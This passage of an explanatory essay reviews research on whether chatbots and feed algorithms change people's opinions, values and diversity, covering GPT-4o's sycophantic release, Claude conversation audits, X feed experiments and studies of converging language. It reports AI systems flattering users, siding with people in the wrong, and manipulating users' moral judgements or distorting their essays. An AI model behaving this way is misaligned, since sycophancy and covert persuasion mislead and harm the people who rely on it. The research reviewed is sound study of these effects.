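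The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a real product more sycophantic without anyone intending it, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence linking sycophancy to training on human preferences is observational. That evidence often doesn't show whether the cause is the reward, the algorithm that optimises for it, or the combination of the two.

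Besides training, OpenAI's choice of which version to release also played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the version did best in trials because users came back more often. Managers approved it even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Choosing between versions this way works much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, and it can favour lasting effects on users even if training rewards only single replies.

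The public reaction supports the critics who expect people to adapt. Users noticed the flattery within days, and their complaints got it removed. But Harlan Stewart of MIRI, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that people noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality cannot suit everyone. A model that flattered only the people who enjoy flattery would have provoked fewer complaints, and the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that training could produce such a model.

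### Does flattery change people?

A system could learn to please people without changing them. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, a Stanford team tested whether flattery changes people. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports that the team first gave 11 AI models about 2,000 stories from an online forum. Most forum readers had decided that the writer of each story was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

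In an experiment with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

The same behaviour changed people and made them more favourable to the chatbot, so a developer who trained a model on users' approval would reward it for making people more self-righteous, even unintentionally. However, the changes followed a single conversation and may fade, as the effects of political persuasion do. Becoming less willing to apologise after one quarrel is also a much smaller change than coming to hold different values.

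Ratings from everyday use support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Advice on relationships and lifestyle carried a higher risk. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

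In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies to help train a chatbot. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. This suggests that the incentive remains even when developers do not train directly on clicks or thumbs-up ratings. These results do not establish that Claude behaved this way because training had rewarded it. People may also approve of such conversations because they really want somebody else to decide for them.

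About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This is well below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested, but they saw little sign that the targeting weakened as susceptible users became rarer. Sycophancy also varies by subject. According to Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance on spirituality, and in 25% of those on relationships. People have few ways to check an answer on these subjects.

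### Experiments on real feeds

Social-media feeds have learned from human responses for much longer than chatbots have. Researchers can test whether a feed affects people's opinions by giving some users the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and ranks the posts, and others a chronological one.

The best-known test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. According to Bocconi University, switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. In experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 9,000 people used a site that resembled YouTube, and slanting its video recommendations had only limited effects on their views about policy. The experiments measured short-term effects, so they could not rule out a gradual change over months.

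Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, got a different result on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

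These changes in average opinion amount to about one person in twenty. The feed did not change which party people said they supported. This fits the general pattern that opinions on current issues change more easily than deeper loyalties, though seven weeks may be too short to change a loyalty.

Switching off X's algorithm had little effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why the earlier Meta experiment found no change when it removed an algorithm from people who had already been using it. Meta's algorithm may already have influenced them in ways that lasted after it was removed. But the platforms, years and algorithms all differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

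The lasting effect on X also somewhat supports the idea that influence can continue without constant correction. Once people had chosen to follow the activists, the algorithm did not need to keep pushing them towards the activists' posts.

### A changed opinion is not a learned strategy

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a feed changed people's opinions, but not that the algorithm had learned to change them because doing so increased engagement. According to Nature Asia's summary of the findings, X's algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. It might have done so because those posts got more immediate clicks, or because of how X's engineers had designed it. In either case, the shift in opinion could have been a side effect that brought the feed no further engagement. Use of the platform rose along with conservative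 opinions, but one need not have caused the other.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether an algorithm exploits its influence over people by comparing its recommendations with those it would make if it were trained in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the recommendations would differ, the algorithm is exploiting its influence; otherwise it is not, however much it affects people. In their simulation, training would not have favoured showing left-wing users articles they disliked if those articles had not made them more partisan.

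These field experiments instead compare an algorithm with a chronological feed, or one set of recommendations with another, so they measure the total effect on people, whatever its cause. Chatbot tests have a similar gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well they work, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. This helps identify a model that manipulates people unprompted, but it does not show whether the model learned to do this from its reward or from the human writing it was first trained on.

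The remedy depends on the cause. A path-specific objective of the kind Farquhar and colleagues propose could help if a feed has learned to polarise people because polarised users click more. If the polarisation is only a side effect, the feed's owners would have to change which posts it shows.

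## Whether AI use changes values and reduces human diversity

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions about policies. A system that mastered people would have to change what they value, and few researchers have tested anything close to that. Critics who argue that human diversity would limit such a system also tend to assume that people will stay as different as they are today, although hundreds of millions of people now consult the same few AI systems.

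### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

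| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Discussed something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Political persuasion usually fades, so an effect that was just as large after two weeks would be remarkable. But the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question again. The bottom row of the table would not show this drift. If someone's ratings of two acts move from 3 and 7 to 4 and 6 without any persuasion, the average stays at 5.

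Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Neither group had changed significantly immediately after the conversation, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also narrowed the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings, so the two-week figures for leniency overstate the chatbot's effect.

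The chatbot may not have changed anyone's values either. Each act was described in a single sentence, and the chatbot was instructed to raise matters such as motives, outside pressure and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who came to imagine that the manager had no better candidate would have changed a belief about the case, but might disapprove of favouritism as much as before. The researchers also chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so the experiment is a poor guide to firm convictions. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts.

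### Whom people want to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a preference that matters more in everyday life, between AI and human company. In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

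Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The participants' first choices suggest an explanation for this gap other than AI drawing people away from human contact.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the conversation | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Another person (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

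Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do so again. The comparison is rough because only the second question was about a future experience. But people who talked to a stranger also found the stranger less judgemental than they had expected.

A longer study, run with OpenAI, is better evidence of a shift towards AI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

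| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use of ChatGPT therefore did not change the preference unless the conversations were personal, or at least free to become so. This time the question did not limit the human option to strangers. Most participants still wanted to confide in people after the month.

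The study has serious weaknesses. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The personal group also started 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a gap in groups of this size, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but this cannot correct for every such difference. They also measured what people said they would choose, and did not check whether anyone confided less in friends.

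Participants may have discovered that ChatGPT was a better listener than they had thought. Russell would call this an update, because what they wanted from a listener need not have changed. In the short experiments, five minutes with an AI raised people's opinion of the support it could give. Even so, a person who takes personal problems to a chatbot gives it more of the regular contact that a controller would need to correct its own mistakes. Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to prefer AI at the end. The researchers did not vary validation experimentally, so people who already liked confiding in AI may have invited more of it.

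### Letting an AI system judge

In their study of everyday conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues also looked for people who let it make moral judgements for them. They classed regularly making requests like "tell me if I'm a good person" as a moderate risk of distorted value judgements, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance as a severe risk.

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest separately for the risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships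 and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. The absence of distorted value judgements is only weak evidence that Claude doesn't change people's values, because a person who kept none of their old values would not regret losing them.

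The grades are also uncertain. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that wrongly grading one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for most of them. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed.

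### How people could become more alike

One way is for many people to draw on the same source. Suppose that people hold different positions on a 100-point scale, and that consulting the source moves each of them a fraction *w* of the way towards its position *s*:

new position = (1 − w) × old position + w × s

The distance between any two people then shrinks by the fraction *w*. If *w* is 10%, two people who start 50 points apart are 45 points apart after one consultation and about 17 apart after ten, if nothing else renews their differences. This happens whatever the value of *s*, and whether or not anybody chose that value. But if the source is sycophantic and agrees with what each user already thinks, *s* differs from user to user and their views don't converge in this way.

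*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares chatbots to early broadcasting because in both cases many people listen to very few sources. Unlike broadcast listeners, each chatbot user gets a different answer, but the answers all reflect the same tendencies.

AI use may also change people's tastes through feedback. A recommendation feed learns from what people choose, and people may come to like what it shows them. The effect on diversity depends on whose choices the feed learns from. A feed that learns from each user separately may narrow users' tastes in different directions, as in Russell's click-through argument, and leave them less alike. A feed that shows everyone whatever is most popular overall may give them all the same tastes.

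Earlier research on recommender systems often focused on people moving to extremes. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that users consistently moved from milder to more extreme content. This pattern does not show how much the recommendations contributed, and later field experiments on social media have had mixed results.

Chatbots create another feedback loop if companies train new models on text that people wrote with the help of old ones. Yakura and colleagues explain that researchers had expected original human language to keep models' output from becoming steadily less varied. Human language is less effective at this if people have begun to talk like the models.

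### How similar AI systems' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and practically identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen produced the same motto for a social-media page, word for word.

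As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original research, 61% of pairs answering the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

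Nobody in this exchange measured how varied people's own answers would be. In a new sample of 750 answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80% compared time to a river, but people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus. They collected a few human answers for comparison but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also found that rewording a request can make the answers more varied. Asking the model to write a metaphor as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the obvious choice, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase.

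Training may partly explain the similarity. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a set of answers and found that they often disagreed about which was better. The reward models developers use in training matched the average human rating less closely on these disputed answers. A developer who trains towards a single score could therefore discard answers that many people would have liked, although the researchers did not establish that this is why models sound alike.

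### Whether people start to sound like them

Yakura and colleagues searched transcripts of 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They estimated each word's expected frequency from a mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected frequency between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

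"Delve" then fell to about 15% below its expected level in the same podcasts, and even further below it in podcasts generally. By then the public recognised it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. People can therefore reject a habit they picked up from AI, at least when it becomes notorious. Less conspicuous words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels.

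In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot in a picture-guessing game used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar extent, but a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

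None of this shows that speech has become less varied overall. Words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer in the podcasts, so speakers may have added to their vocabulary without dropping many words.

The evidence on writing is more worrying, because AI can change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55, chosen at random, use a chatbot however they liked. About half of these relied on it heavily, and the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher in this group than among people without a chatbot. The heavy users' essays were also more alike. These users felt the writing was less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with it.

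The other participants with access to the chatbot, who used it lightly or not at all, wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access. This suggests that having AI available does not by itself reduce variety. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions on the subject.

A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

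### What convergence would mean for control

If people came to respond more alike, an optimiser would need fewer different messages to influence them, and testing a message on a few people would reveal more about how everyone else would respond. The argument that human diversity limits an optimiser relies on people's present differences, so it may not hold after decades of AI use.

But the evidence of convergence is mostly about wording. Someone can start saying "mug" instead of "cup" without changing what they want to drink. A student who submits a neutral essay may still have a firm opinion about money. And people who share a vocabulary, or even a set of values, can respond differently to the same message, as Tom and his neighbour do to the leaflet.

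AI writing can affect decisions even if nobody's values change. Abdulhai and colleagues used software that classified 21% of the reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference as AI-written. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the others and put less weight on how clear and significant the research was. The software may have misclassified some reviews, but if the pattern is real, AI-written reviews could change which research the conference rewards.

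Convergence can also happen without anyone controlling it. Controlling people through a common source requires somebody or some optimiser to choose the source's position and hold it there while people keep listening. Yakura and colleagues simulated a population whose members copy one another, and added one source that never changes its position. When that source was connected to many people, it had far more influence than an ordinary member who also never changed position, and its influence reached people who had no direct contact with it. A company that runs a popular chatbot has a similar role. But the simulated people did not become suspicious of what they were copying, whereas real speakers dropped "delve" once they associated it with AI.
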